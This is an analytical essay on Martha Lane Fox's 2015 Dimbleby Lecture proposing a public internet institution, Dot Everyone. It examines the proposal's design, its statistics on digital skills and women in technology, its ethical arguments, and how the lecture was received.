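# Martha Lane Fox's 2015 Dimbleby Lecture and its proposal for a public internet institution

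## The lecture and the institution it proposed

On 30 March 2015 the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox gave the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture, in which she called on Britain to create a new public institution named Dot Everyone. It would teach the country about the internet, bring more women into technology and work on the ethical questions the internet raises. No government set it up, but the idea led to a charity, Doteveryone, which operated from 2015 to 2020.

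The lecture commemorates Richard Dimbleby, a BBC broadcaster who died in 1965. The BBC has televised one almost every year since 1972, usually by somebody eminent in politics, science or business. Christine Lagarde, head of the International Monetary Fund, gave the one before Lane Fox's. Lane Fox spoke for about forty minutes from the Information Age gallery of the Science Museum in London. Parliament had dissolved that day for the general election of 7 May. Bloor Research acknowledged in *Lady Soho and Dot Everyone* (2015) that nothing could happen before May, and urged readers to press their candidates about the idea until then. Lane Fox's petition, as reported in UKTN's *Martha Lane Fox launches Change.org petition for a digital public space* (2015), called on the prime minister to create the institution, although nobody yet knew who would hold that office after the election.

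Lane Fox had standing with both business and government. She founded the travel website lastminute.com with Brent Hoberman in 1998, floated it in 2000 and sold it in 2005, according to the short biography in her *Dot Everyone!! Power, the Internet and You* (2016). The government appointed her its digital inclusion champion in 2009, and a report from that work led to the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office team that redesigned British public services for the web. Mike Bracken, who ran the team, wrote in *Thank you, Martha* (2013) that her report "gave us a mission and a mandate". By the time of the lecture she sat in the House of Lords as a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party, and chaired Go ON UK, a digital skills charity she had founded in 2012. She had already seen her report lead to a working part of government, which may explain her confidence that a lecture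 could do the same.

### The public origins of the internet

Her premise was that public money had paid for much of the internet's early development. ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, was a US Defense Department project. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, worked out packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks that travel separately and rejoin at the far end. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and did not patent it, so anybody could build on it for free.

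Turning to the present, Lane Fox (2015) describes the internet's values in *Dot Everyone*, the lecture excerpt published by the Science Museum, as a long dialogue between companies and public bodies in which the "civic, public, non-commercial side" now needed more weight. She argued that a few large American companies had come to shape most of what people did online and dominated the debate about it. Finextra's *co-founder wants Britain to be brilliant at net* (2015) reports her statistic that the only British website in the global top 100 belonged to the BBC, a public broadcaster.

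But the history supports less of her argument than she suggested. ARPANET, packet switching and the web were pieces of engineering, and they are good evidence that public budgets can produce shared technology which companies later use. They don't show whether a country needs an institution to teach people about the internet and think about its ethics. Her case for that depends on the present imbalance, which would be just as real if private firms had built the whole network.

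### Mandate, money and levers

Dot Everyone was to be an independent organisation that drew its power from government and its mandate from the public, who would set its agenda and take part in its work. Lane Fox disliked the word "institution" for it and promised "no grey suits, no dusty buildings". She was vague about how several million people would set an agenda. In *everyone or .science?*, an admiring but sometimes critical response, Neylon noted that Lane Fox advocated agile and flat governance (short cycles of work, frequent revision, few ranks) only in passing.

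In the BBC's transcript of the lecture, Lane Fox suggests that the money could come from reorganising existing public funds, from large technology companies or from crowdfunding. After five years of austerity, it was prudent not to ask for a new budget line.

She divided the institution's means of influence into hard levers, which were powers to require things, and soft levers, which were ways to persuade. The Independent's *Free the internet from commercial interests, says Martha Lane Fox* (2015) quotes her definition of the hard levers as "a clear mandate from government" that would let the body "take certain actions". In the transcript she gives two examples. Government would refuse contracts to firms whose workforce lacked digital skills, meaning the ability to use the internet for basic tasks such as searching, communicating, buying and staying safe. Parliamentarians and civil servants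 would also have to take a course on the internet. The soft levers were written reports and, above all, prototypes, which were working versions of a public service that would show people what it could be like if redesigned.

Dot Everyone could have used the soft levers by itself, with some money and a few good designers, but not the hard ones. Government departments sign government contracts, and only Parliament can oblige its own members to take a course, so each hard lever required a standing promise from someone else to act on the institution's advice. GDS had worked under a similar promise, but it was inside the Cabinet Office, close to the ministers it answered to. Lane Fox wanted that sort of backing for a body outside government.

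Readers of the speech disagreed about whether it proposed hard powers. Matthew Taylor, then chief executive of the RSA, a London society that promotes social reform, saw an advance copy and described an agency "part funded and part licensed by Government" that would work through persuasion, thought leadership and partnership "rather than regulation". That description does not fit the speech's example of a rule shutting firms out of public contracts. Taylor either did not read such examples as serious proposals or, at least as plausibly, thought only the softer version could survive.

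Finally, Lane Fox proposed a time limit. Dot Everyone would carry out 50 projects in ten years and then face a severe assessment, after which it would probably close. This discipline is attractive because public bodies seldom volunteer for it, and it suits a programme of prototypes. It fits less well with the rest of the lecture. She called for "the definitive public institution for our digital age" and invited comparison with the BBC and the NHS, neither of which was founded to last only a decade. The teaching would also never be finished, because new members enter Parliament at every election and new technology keeps reaching everyone else. Another body would have had to take over the course and the contract rule when Dot Everyone closed.

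### Buurtzorg as a prototype

Her fullest example of what a prototype might show was Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-nursing organisation whose name means "neighbourhood care". It had 7,000 nurses and an office staff of 30, and she said the same approach could save Britain £6 billion.

The staffing figures are sound. The Open University gives the same ones, and counts from other years show steady growth. The Commonwealth Fund's *Can a Dutch Import Transform Home Care in the U.S.?* gives 8,000 nurses in 700 teams by 2015, and *Buurtzorg*, a Harvard case study by Bernstein, Sandino and colleagues (2022), gives over 10,000 in about 900 teams by 2022. Each team has at most twelve nurses, who organise their own work without a manager. The teams share a web system, BuurtzorgWeb, which does much of the work an office would otherwise do.

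Doing without managers accounts for only part of Buurtzorg's savings. In its own slides, Buurtzorg (2018) puts its overheads at 8% of costs, against an average of 25%. A typical provider that spends €100 therefore delivers €75 of care. An organisation with 8% overheads could deliver the same care for about €81.50, a saving of just over 18%. Buurtzorg claims savings of up to 40%, so more than half of the effect has to come from something other than lower overheads.

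Buurtzorg costs more per hour than other providers but less overall, because its clients need fewer hours of care. According to a post on the LSE blogs, Ernst & Young found savings of roughly 40% despite the higher hourly cost, and KPMG found a 50% reduction in hours of care. The two figures could be consistent, since halving the hours while paying a fifth more for each would cut the bill by 40%, but they come from separate studies, so this is only a check on plausibility. Buurtzorg says its nurses do more prevention and finish with each client sooner. Bernstein and his co-authors also report client satisfaction 30% above the average of comparable organisations, which counts against the suspicion that the nurses simply do less.

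The £6 billion figure may have been scaled up from a Dutch estimate. A commercial blog post, SUE Behavioural Design's *Buurtzorg case study*, attributes to Ernst & Young an estimate that the Netherlands would save €2 billion a year if all its home care worked this way. Adjusting that for Britain's population, which was nearly four times as large, and converting it at the early 2015 exchange rate gives about £5.5 billion. The similarity may be a coincidence. If someone did calculate the figure this way, it relies on Britain having spent as much per head on home nursing as the Netherlands and having had as much waste to remove, and neither is a safe assumption.

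Britain later tried the model in TICC, a project on community care. It ended with a report, *TICC A Retrospective* (2025), which concludes that British nurses are well able to manage themselves when their employers let them. The report also lists some 250 barriers and challenges, by far the largest group of which concerned an unwelcoming system around the teams. This is a problem for the theory of soft levers, under which a prototype is supposed to persuade by working. A self-managing team inside a health service built for managed ones may not work well enough to persuade anybody, however good the nurses are. Buurtzorg is also an odd example of putting "the internet at the heart of design", since most of its saving depends on how nurses look after people, and the web system mostly explains the small office.

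### The earlier proposals

Lane Fox credited three others who had called for something public on the internet in the previous few years.

The most recent was the Warwick Commission, a group of cultural leaders who had spent a year with the University of Warwick examining Britain's creative industries. In February 2015 they recommended a "Digital Public Space", which Arts Professional described as a kind of digital library of the country's artistic and cultural assets, open to everybody on equal terms. The phrase was older, and the journalist Jemima Kiss traced the idea to BBC staff in 2010 (*A digital public space is Britain’s missing national institution*). Tony Ageh, who ran the development of the BBC's archives, had been its most persistent advocate. His *Guaranteeing access to the UK's 'collective abundance'* (2012) described an open digital environment that would put the public's needs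 first.

By February 2015 Ageh wanted a good deal more than an archive. In a speech at Royal Holloway, as CST Online reported it, he proposed that every citizen should have a right to free, anonymous and permanent internet bandwidth, and through it to museums, libraries, public broadcasters and government services. He tied this to a rethinking of the television licence fee, the charge on households that pays for the BBC. Ageh was in the audience at the Science Museum, according to a blog post by another guest, *See a future in Dot Everybody…?*

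Tom Steinberg had founded mySociety, a charity that builds civic websites. In its *It’s time to talk about Digital Public Service Corporations* (2014), he complained that organisations like the BBC are storytellers, whereas much of the internet consists of tools and services. He argued that the market supplied some of these badly, such as security (the Heartbleed flaw had exposed much of the web that April), services that respect privacy or do without advertising, and online spaces where women are safe. He wanted a public corporation to make tools, as public broadcasters make programmes. He admitted that he did not know how big it should be, what its mission should be or which country should go first, though he thought Britain a "highly unlikely" candidate.

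Dot Everyone had a wider remit than these proposals but would have provided less. Ageh would have given people a connection and an archive, and Steinberg would have given them software. Lane Fox's plan would have given them lessons, advice and some demonstrations, and they would have had to wait for a department or company to take up a demonstration and run it. That made her plan much cheaper, and it is easier to imagine a prime minister accepting it. It also meant that Dot Everyone would not itself have reduced anyone's dependence on the large platforms, which was the imbalance she had started from.

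### What she left undecided

Steinberg had asked how such bodies should be regulated "to stop them going bad" and how to persuade citizens to pay for them. Lane Fox answered neither question in her lecture. She did not say what legal form Dot Everyone would take, and its powers would depend on that. A charity can publish reports and build prototypes, but it cannot bar a firm from a government contract. A statutory body might, if Parliament gave it that power, though a later Parliament could take the power away. She also named no budget, so it is hard to know what she meant by 50 projects. A report on children's rights online and a working nursing service modelled on Buurtzorg each count as one project, but the nursing service would cost at least hundreds of times more.

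The hardest gap in the proposal is independence, because every source of money Lane Fox mentioned has an owner with interests. Reorganised public funds would leave the institution exposed to ministers, who could reorganise them again. Large technology companies would be funding an institution meant to counter their own influence. Crowdfunding avoids both problems, but the money tends to arrive in bursts, and the donors are unlikely to be people who have never been online. The BBC, her favourite precedent, has a royal charter and a licence fee to keep some distance between it and the government of the day, yet its managers still spend years at a time worrying about the next funding settlement.

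Before the broadcast, Taylor wrote that the trouble with asking the state to protect people online is that "the state is part of what we need protection from". Lane Fox clearly agreed, since her lecture cited the finding that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had collected data in bulk and undermined encryption. An institution that took her ethical brief seriously would have had to tell the ministers responsible for GCHQ that the state was part of the problem, and those same ministers would have controlled the institution's formal powers.

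## The case for public understanding, women in technology and ethics

Lane Fox spent most of the lecture on education, the first of the three jobs she proposed for Dot Everyone. Women in technology came second, and ethics got the least time and the least evidence. The three arguments vary considerably in quality, and each remedy fits only part of the evidence.

### Leaders who do not understand the internet

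She began with the people in charge. Too many politicians and senior civil servants, Lane Fox said, thought that "getting" digital meant running a Twitter account or taking an iPad to meetings, and their ignorance made them afraid of headlines about failed government IT. Company directors were no better. The boards of the FTSE 100 had four digital executives between them, although she was "willing to wager" that at least 80% of board discussions had a digital element. Journalists let both groups get away with it by asking politicians about the price of milk and never about the price of broadband. (David and Jonathan Dimbleby, the broadcaster's sons, got this advice by name.)

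Her evidence that things could change was GDS, which had worked with departments to save more than a billion pounds in three years by redesigning services such as the application for a lasting power of attorney. This is good evidence that government can build decent online services, but weaker evidence for the compulsory course she wanted parliamentarians and civil servants to take. GDS hired people who already knew how to design services and gave them a minister's backing, and most of the cabinet could stay as ignorant as before. If GDS is the model, the remedy for ignorance at the top is more specialists with authority, and a course would at best get ministers to listen to them.

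She blamed a lack of imagination in boardrooms for Britain's low spending on research and development, which she put at 1.8% of GDP against 4.5% in the United States. The American figure is wrong. It was about 2.7% in 2013, according to OECD data, and 4.5% would have exceeded even South Korea and Israel, the top spenders. Britain did spend much less than America, but the gap was about one percentage point rather than 2.7. Her boardroom explanation is more doubtful, because Britain's economy depends heavily on finance and other services, which do little formal research. That probably explains more of the gap than the number of digital executives does.

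Another of her statistics is American, although she applied it to the UK. She said that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users there, television 13 and the web four. The US Department of Commerce published these figures in 1998. They cannot describe Britain, where 50 million people were well over four-fifths of the population in the mid-1990s. On her own figure of 76% of Britons using the internet every day, the country had only just got near 50 million daily users by 2015. The mistake does not affect her argument, since the web spread quickly in both countries.

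### Ten million people without basic skills

Lane Fox said that 10 million adults lacked basic digital skills, half of them over 65 and half of working age. She also said that 90% of new jobs in the country required such skills.

No later figure is exactly comparable with this one, because the definition keeps changing. Age UK's *Only 43% of over-65s have basic digital skills* (2015) reports that in October 2015 Go ON UK, Lane Fox's own charity, counted 12.6 million adults without basic skills, the first count under a new definition. The increase presumably reflects the new definition rather than a loss of skills since the lecture.

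The main current measure of digital skills is a survey run by the polling company Ipsos for Lloyds Banking Group. People reach the Foundation Level if they can do eight starting tasks by themselves, such as opening a browser or setting up a Wi-Fi connection (Ipsos, *Lloyds Essential Digital Skills 2025*, 2025). The "skills for life" cover five areas: communicating, handling information, transacting, solving problems, and being safe and legal online. One task in each area is enough to qualify, so a person can have the skills for life without the foundations. Digital Unite (2026), an organisation that promotes volunteer digital teaching, notes that 92% of adults qualify in this way but only 53% can do every task.

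| Count | What people lacked | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lane Fox, March 2015 | Communicating, searching, transacting and staying safe | 10 million |
| Go ON UK, October 2015 | Basic digital skills, newly defined | 12.6 million |
| Lloyds 2025, skills for life | Any task at all in at least one of five areas | About 4 million (8%) |
| Lloyds 2025, Foundation Level | At least one of eight starting tasks | About 8 million (15%) |
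| Lloyds 2025, every life task | At least one of 26 tasks | About 25 million (47%) |

Her definition most resembles the skills for life, so the closest comparison is between 10 million then and about 4 million now. That looks like a large improvement, though the lenient one-task rule may account for some of it. More recently, *Measuring progress on digital inclusion* (2025), by Good Things Foundation, a charity that helps people get online, reports no change in the share below the Foundation Level and a rise from 7% to 8% in the share without the skills for life. It also warns that changes to the questions make it hard to compare years. Comparison will soon be interrupted again, because the government is taking the framework over from Lloyds, rewriting it and relaunching the survey in 2027, according to the *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2026), a progress report by the Department for Science,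 Innovation and Technology.

Her point about working age needs similar care, because the age profile depends on who is counted. In October 2026 Good Things Foundation's *Three-quarters of adults facing digital barriers are of working age* counted 62% of all adults as facing barriers, using a far wider definition than hers. About three-quarters of British adults are under 65, so that group has much the same age profile as adults in general. People with no internet at home are much older. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found in 2026 that they made up 6% of adults and that 83% of them were 65 or over, as ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026) reports. The share of people aged 16 and over without internet at home had fallen from 13% in 2019 to 5% in 2024, according to Ofcom's *A demographic deep dive into internet adoption*.

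Lane Fox told the story of Mary, a disabled woman in Newcastle who cared full-time for her disabled husband and was becoming depressed until a local volunteer taught her to use the internet. Mary said it saved her life. Teaching clearly helps people like her. It is less clear that it would help the 68% of adults without home internet who told Ofcom they were not interested or saw no need, or the 81% of people without it who, in Ofcom's *Barriers to Household Connectivity*, were unlikely or certain not to get it. A teacher would have to persuade them first. Some people may also say "not interested" out of politeness when they find the internet too expensive or too frightening, and lessons help only with the fear.

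Mary's teacher was a volunteer who lived nearby, and later evidence favours local teaching of this kind over national provision. Ipsos found that people over 65 were more likely to ask someone for advice (45%) than to teach themselves (31%), and DSIT concluded that trusted local people and institutions give this help best. A national body could fund such help and find out which kinds work, but the teaching itself would have to be done locally.

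Her case for something bigger looks stronger than it did in 2015 because the present effort is so small. More than 5,000 community organisations and libraries in the Good Things Foundation network supported just over 150,000 people in a year. At that rate they would need about fifty years to reach the 8 million below the Foundation Level. The government's Digital Inclusion Innovation Fund, part of its first plan on the subject for a decade, had £11.9 million, or about £1.50 for each of those 8 million people. Its English projects had to do all their work between November 2025 and March 2026, a constraint that an institution with ten years to run would have avoided. DSIT's *Digital Inclusion Innovation Fund* (2026) recommended longer timeframes for future programmes.

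### The £18 billion from small firms

Lane Fox said that only 30% of small and medium-sized firms bought or sold online, and that helping every small business to understand digital technology would add £18 billion to the economy. She called this "our" estimate, apparently meaning Go ON UK's, and did not explain how it was calculated. Britain had a little over five million such firms, so the gain would average about £3,500 each, which is not implausible.

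The trouble is that the sum includes sales that one business gains at another's expense. Lane Fox's example was a beauty salon that nobody can find through a search engine. If the salon fixes this, most of its new customers will come from other salons, and the economy as a whole will gain very little. Her other suggestion, that the salon could order its supplies more cheaply online, is more likely to produce a real saving.

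Newer estimates measure different things, so they do not settle the matter. The economic consultancy CEBR values full digital inclusion at £13 billion, a figure cited in Good Things Foundation's *Only 1 in 3 UK adults are 'comfortably online'* (2026). Digital Unite cites an estimate of more than £23 billion a year from teaching the workforce essential digital skills. Organisations that promote digital skills publicised both of these figures and Lane Fox's own. Her argument does not depend on her figure, since a person who cannot apply for a job online has a good enough claim to some help, whatever that help adds to GDP.

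### Women in technology: fairness

Lane Fox opened the lecture by describing a 1998 meeting at which she and Hoberman pitched lastminute.com to the only investor who had agreed to see them. After the pitch, his one question was "What happens if you get pregnant?"

Lane Fox used the story to introduce an argument about fairness. She said women made up 14% of the technology sector, compared with 24% of the House of Lords. She put their share at under 10% among technology investors and in the low single digits in the best-paid technical jobs. ITPro's *Martha Lane Fox* reports that in an interview the week before, she had instead put the share of women in the technology workforce at 16%, citing a study by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Her claim that men wrote about 98% of the code behind the internet and the web was a guess, which she introduced with "I reckon".

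The history Lane Fox told supports her case better than the statistics do. Ada Lovelace is often credited as the first computer scientist, women broke codes at Bletchley Park and worked on Colossus, and early computing employed many women in the 1950s and 1960s. Stephanie Shirley founded an all-female software company in the 1960s, recruited mothers and housewives whom other firms would not consider, and signed her sales letters "Stevie" to get a hearing. Her staff programmed the black box for Concorde. This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that women lack the aptitude or interest for technology. Some men in the industry still doubt women's aptitude: a 2023 Fawcett Society study, cited in DSIT's *Launch of Women in Tech taskforce* (2025), found that 20% of men in technology thought women inherently less suited to the work. Lane Fox admitted that she did not know exactly how the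 women had disappeared.

Lane Fox's remedies included a national challenge to find ideas and free education and training for every unemployed woman. These would increase the number of women with technical skills, which she wanted for an economic reason: she expected the sector to need a million more people by 2020. They would not have helped her in 1998, when she needed £600,000 from an investor who would look at her business plan, because training unemployed women does not change how investors behave.

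### Women in technology: better products

Her second argument was that mixed teams build better things. Apple had released its Health app without a way to track periods, and she doubted this would have happened with a senior woman in the organisation. Twitter had been slow to deal with the abuse of women, and by her account its chief executive had acknowledged the connection. The claim that mixed teams build better things needs different evidence from the argument from fairness, and could be false even if that argument is true.

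The examples offer some support for the argument, since someone who has periods is more likely to notice that a health app doesn't track them. But Apple added period tracking in September 2015, within six months of the lecture, so public complaint may be as effective as a change of management in fixing such omissions. A company can also ask its users what they need, whoever its designers are.

As general evidence, she said that "the best predictor of an effective team is the presence of women". This seems to come from an experiment that Anita Woolley and colleagues published in *Science* in 2010, and it overstates what they found. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as puzzles and negotiations, and looked for factors that correlated with good performance across all of them. The share of women in a group correlated with its score at 0.23, which accounts for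 about 5% of the variation. Evenness of turn-taking in conversation correlated more strongly. The researchers thought women improved the scores largely because they did better on a test of reading emotions in other people's eyes.

Later work is mixed. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people, published in 2017, and found that members' individual intelligence explained most of a group's performance and the number of women explained none of it. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people and again found a benefit from women, again through social perceptiveness. So there may be a modest effect on short laboratory tasks, but "best predictor" is wrong on any reading. The error seriously weakens her argument about products, for which this was the only general evidence she offered, but does not affect her argument about fairness.

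The government now makes both arguments, along with an economic one. In her foreword to the 2026 findings of the Women in Tech Taskforce, which advises ministers, the then technology secretary Liz Kendall wrote that women's access to technology jobs was a matter of principle, made good economic sense and was necessary for technology to work for everybody. She gave the example of AI recruitment tools that favour male candidates, and attributed that bias to the people who build them. This harm is much more serious than a missing feature in a health app, but it is not obviously better evidence that the makeup of a team affects what it builds, since such tools can pick up bias from the text they learn from, and would do so even if women had built them. A mixed team might be quicker to test for it.

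### Women in technology: the figures now

In the latest figures from BCS's *Supercharging the trend of women choosing tech careers*, women held 22% of specialist technology jobs, compared with 49% of all jobs. BCS calculates that equal representation would have meant 530,000 more women in these roles in 2024. The taskforce prefers a figure of 29%, from a Tech Talent Charter survey that also counts non-binary people. Neither the 22% nor the 29% can safely be compared with Lane Fox's 14%, because she did not define it. The 16% from her interview is a better starting point because it also came from BCS.

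Women's share rose from 16% to 22% in about ten years. That is slow, but at the average pace since 2015 the share would reach 49% in about 45 years, if the trend continues. DSIT makes progress sound slower by repeating a claim, which goes back to a 2023 BCS report, that equality will take 283 years at the current pace. Computer Weekly's *BCS report shows lack of improvement in tech diversity* gives some of the background, reporting that the share had grown by one point in the five years to 2020.

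Lane Fox wanted Britain to be "the best place to be a female technologist in the world", which is harder to measure than the taskforce's goal of gender parity in the sector, set out in DSIT's *Women in Tech Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce's remit also includes how funding reaches women who start companies. Lane Fox's 1998 story was about this problem, but her remedies did not address it. Anne-Marie Imafidon, who co-chairs the taskforce, founded Stemettes, one of the projects Lane Fox praised in the lecture. As of November 2026, according to the UK government's *Women in Tech Taskforce*, the group had collected evidence but had not yet published its recommendations.

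That evidence came from 570 people who chose to respond, 95% of them women, so it cannot be generalised to the whole sector. Still, 74% wanted a better culture in teams and organisations, and 78% thought help with returning to work would keep more women in the industry. Respondents said the sector penalises people who take time off to have children, so many firms evidently still deal badly with the issue the investor raised in 1998.

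### Ethics and the rule of law online

Lane Fox's third claim was that Google and Facebook were "writing the answers" to the internet's moral questions because public institutions lacked the expertise to do so. Oddly, her main evidence was about GCHQ's surveillance rather than either company.

She credited the findings about bulk collection and encryption to the leaks by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, and to a tribunal "this year", which conflates several things. On 6 February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled on data that GCHQ received from its American counterpart, the NSA. It held that the arrangements had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public did not know what safeguards governed them, and had become lawful once the government disclosed the safeguards during the case. Two months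 earlier it had found the legal regime for GCHQ's own bulk interception lawful. The allegation about encryption came from Snowden's documents, and the tribunal did not rule on it.

The mistake weakens Lane Fox's argument that the law was poor because the people who wrote it did not understand the technology. The tribunal objected to secrecy, and training could not have taught parliamentarians about safeguards that the government had not published. The state already had experts at GCHQ, which knows as much about encryption as anybody in Britain, but the law was supposed to restrain GCHQ. Parliament lacked expert advice from people with no stake in the outcome, which an independent Dot Everyone might have supplied.

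She compared this with medicine, where nobody would make policy without consulting doctors. The comparison works only up to a point, because an encryption expert can tell Parliament that criminals will also be able to use a weakness made for the police, but not how much privacy to give up for how much safety. Parliament took extensive evidence from technologists before it passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act kept bulk collection, but acknowledged it openly and required judges to approve the warrants. Consultation improved the law, but privacy campaigners did not get what they wanted.

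Lane Fox turned to Magna Carta, then 800 years old, for a remedy, and proposed that Britain write frameworks for the online world that would become as respected as the rule of law. Tim Berners-Lee had begun something similar with his Web We Want campaign. But Magna Carta had force because the barons had taken London and could threaten the king. Pope Innocent III annulled it within ten weeks, and it lasted because later kings reissued it, usually when they needed support or money. A framework for Google would also need somebody able to enforce it, and neither the contract rule nor the compulsory course would have given Dot Everyone any power over what Google does with data.

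In the rest of the argument, Lane Fox asked whether children need different rights online, whether "smart cities" will serve the public or private profit, and what follows from putting the internet into household devices. She offered no answers, which is reasonable because she was proposing an institution to look for them. No survey measures progress on these questions, and the nearest equivalent is legislation. The Information Commissioner's children's code and the Online Safety Act 2023 deal with children, and Ofcom has enforced the Act's child protection duties since July 2025. A separate 2022 Act sets security rules for connected devices. Whatever the merits of these laws, existing institutions wrote them, so the claim that they "can't cope" was too strong. The laws also took between five and ten years, which gives some support to her complaint that Britain was going too slowly.

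The lecture never mentions artificial intelligence. Lane Fox comes closest when she asks how to prepare for the "so called 'second machine age'" and the increased use of robots. By 2026 AI had reached even basic digital skills, the most elementary part of her programme. DSIT is adding AI to the framework for these skills, and Good Things Foundation reports that 72% of adults lack confidence in using it in daily life. Since Lane Fox wanted the public to set the agenda, Dot Everyone could have taken up AI without changing its brief.

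## How the lecture was received

### The petition and the election

Lane Fox ended by asking viewers to sign a Change.org petition calling on the next prime minister to start building Dot Everyone. About 10,600 people had signed by May 2018, according to *3 years on and lots has happened*, an update she sent them (Lane Fox, 2018). She had guessed during the lecture that a million or so people were watching, which would mean that roughly one viewer in a hundred signed, or fewer if some signatories had only read about it. Nobody had to answer a Change.org petition, whereas 10,000 signatures on the government's own petitions site would have earned a written reply. That site had closed for the election on the day she spoke.

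Change.org is an American company that makes money from petitions. Sue Watling, who blogged about digital exclusion at the University of Lincoln, wrote in *Changing discourse of digital exclusion* that as soon as she signed the petition, the site asked her for money to share her signature with others. She sighed at this, given what the lecture had said about commerce. *See a future in Dot Everybody…?* describes paying gladly, on the grounds that the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, had also needed backers at the start.

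Newspapers and the trade press covered the lecture widely. The Independent led on privacy and corporate power, and its headline about freeing the internet from commercial interests went further than Lane Fox, who wanted to balance those interests. BBC News' *Will it be a tech election?* covered the politics. David Cameron gave a long interview on Radio 4 the morning after the lecture, and Lane Fox used Twitter to urge the interviewer to ask about the internet's role in the NHS. The interviewer didn't, but the BBC's writer thought Cameron would have found the question easy anyway, since there was little sign that voters cared about technology and no party was going to oppose faster broadband.

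BBC News gave the proposal a slim chance of appearing in any party's manifesto, and no party seems to have adopted it. The Conservatives promised superfast broadband for 95% of the country and the Liberal Democrats promised a digital bill of rights, but neither promise required a new institution.

Hansard, the official record of Parliament, does not appear to contain a debate on Dot Everyone in 2015. Lane Fox could have sought one herself, but the debate she moved on 7 September 2017 was her first since 2014, according to Doteveryone's *Highlights from the House of Lords digital understanding debate*. Thirty-four peers spoke, including the Astronomer Royal and Alan Sugar. The motion was only to "take note" of the case for better digital understanding, and it did not mention a public institution. A motion of this kind does not commit the government to any action.

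These reactions are weak evidence of public opinion, because most of the people who wrote about the lecture at length worked in technology, education or policy, and no pollster seems to have surveyed the wider public. The BBC reported that the Science Museum audience loved the lecture, but that audience included the BBC's director general.

### An old form for a networked problem

In Computer Weekly's *To make Britain digital we need leaders*, editor Bryan Glick agreed with all of Lane Fox's aims and had doubts only about the institution she proposed. He called it "a very old world solution to a very 21st century challenge" and feared it would gather the digital elite into one body to tell everyone else how great digital is. He argued that the internet had grown from the ground up, and that if a great public body had decided twenty years earlier that everybody would use the web, that decision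 would probably have doomed it.

The history only partly supports Glick. Nobody planned for the whole population to use the web, but public bodies paid for the early network and for the laboratory where Berners-Lee worked. Glick also wanted investment in digital skills and a national broadband network that would reach everyone, whatever the commercial demand, and both need a budget and somebody in charge of it.

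Glick's charge of elitism is harder to dismiss. Lane Fox promised to crowdsource the institution's priorities, but the people who most needed its teaching were the least likely to take part online. She also wanted companies and government departments to send it staff for a year at a time, which would have filled it with the elite Glick objected to.

The best reply to him came from Matt Edgar, a designer of digital services, who shared his liking for networks but signed the petition anyway. Edgar started with the dots in a domain name, which separate levels that different people can run, so the internet can grow without one central body managing it all. He wanted an institution that worked in the same spirit, settling everything in the open, including its location ("not London-by-Default, please"), designing its work with users and delivering in small revisions rather than to a grand plan.

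That would satisfy much of Glick's objection, but it is closer to Edgar's institution than to Lane Fox's. She acknowledged that many small organisations were already working on parts of the problem and said it would be essential to involve them, but she argued for "a more cohesive vision centred around a single entity", which is close to the opposite of Edgar's dots.

Donald Clark, an e-learning entrepreneur, criticised what he saw as a British reflex to found institutions. In *Martha Lane Fox's Dimbleby idea*, Clark (2015) argued that their budgets go on headhunters, an expensive London building and a board of establishment figures. He said that when the first funding runs out, the institution has to find an income, and its own survival becomes the goal. His example was the Institute for Learning, a professional body for further education teachers, which closed in 2014 after membership stopped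 being compulsory. He also said he had emailed his local Digital Catapult, one of a set of state-backed innovation centres, five days earlier and had not received a reply.

The time limit in Lane Fox's plan was a good answer to this, since an organisation that expects to close has less reason to protect itself. But she said only that it "probably needs to make itself redundant", and its staff would have had a decade to build a case for keeping it open.

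Business owners were divided over whether government should be involved. In *It's not OK not to understand the internet anymore* (2015), an article for the Guardian's small business network, Joe Mathewson of the education technology firm Firefly wanted "a fundamentally non-governmental solution", meaning better conditions for entrepreneurs. This might produce more British internet companies, but it is hard to see how it would help a pensioner who cannot use a search engine. Laurie Wang, who founded a group for women in technology, was happy with an institution if it ran like a startup.

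### Whether people can leave the platforms

Glick also argued that Google, Facebook and Apple needed no institutional counterweight, because they became giants through people using them, and people can stop. If everyone tired of Facebook, he wrote, "we can still make it go away". Watling drew the opposite conclusion from the same popularity, arguing that people love the convenience of Amazon and Twitter, that the damage was already done, and that the lecture might be "too little too late".

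The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025), Britain's competition regulator, has since produced evidence on two of Glick's three companies. In October 2025 it found that Google, with more than 90% of British searches, had substantial and entrenched market power in search. Twelve days later the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Apple’s mobile platform* (2025) reached the same finding about Apple. Apple's platform runs on 50–60% of British phones and tablets, and Google's runs on almost all the rest. Few people switch, and relatively few consider it. A new platform would struggle to attract users without apps, or developers without users. The CMA found no development, including in AI, that was likely to end Apple's market power within five years.

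Many people who don't switch phones presumably like the ones they have, so low switching does not prove that they are trapped. But Glick's argument holds only if the possibility of users leaving restrains the companies, and the CMA found that competition for users restrained Apple only to a limited extent. A revenue-sharing agreement between Apple and Google weakened that competition further.

These decisions do not cover Facebook, whose history better supports Glick's view. It took many of its early users from MySpace, and younger people have since moved much of their attention to TikTok. But a 2020 CMA study found that Facebook also had significant market power. On the evidence so far, Watling judged the strength of the platforms better than Glick did.

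Even so, 2015 was not necessarily too late to act. In September, the CMA (2026) published stronger proposals to help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser. The following month, according to the CMA's account of its work on mobile platforms, it consulted on making Apple open the iPhone's contactless chip to other developers on fair terms, so that they could compete with Apple Pay. There would be little need for such measures if leaving were as easy as Glick thought. But the CMA has statutory powers over the companies, and Lane Fox had not proposed such powers for Dot Everyone.

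Before the broadcast, Matthew Taylor had compared three remedies: action by the state, an independent agency like the one Lane Fox proposed, and non-profit platforms such as the Firefox browser and the Linux operating system. He thought national governments could do only so much about a global network. Non-profit platforms, he argued, struggled to grow because large companies could buy out models that threatened them, and because commercial firms such as Uber had taken over the idea of the sharing economy. Wikipedia, which had reached critical mass early, was an exception.

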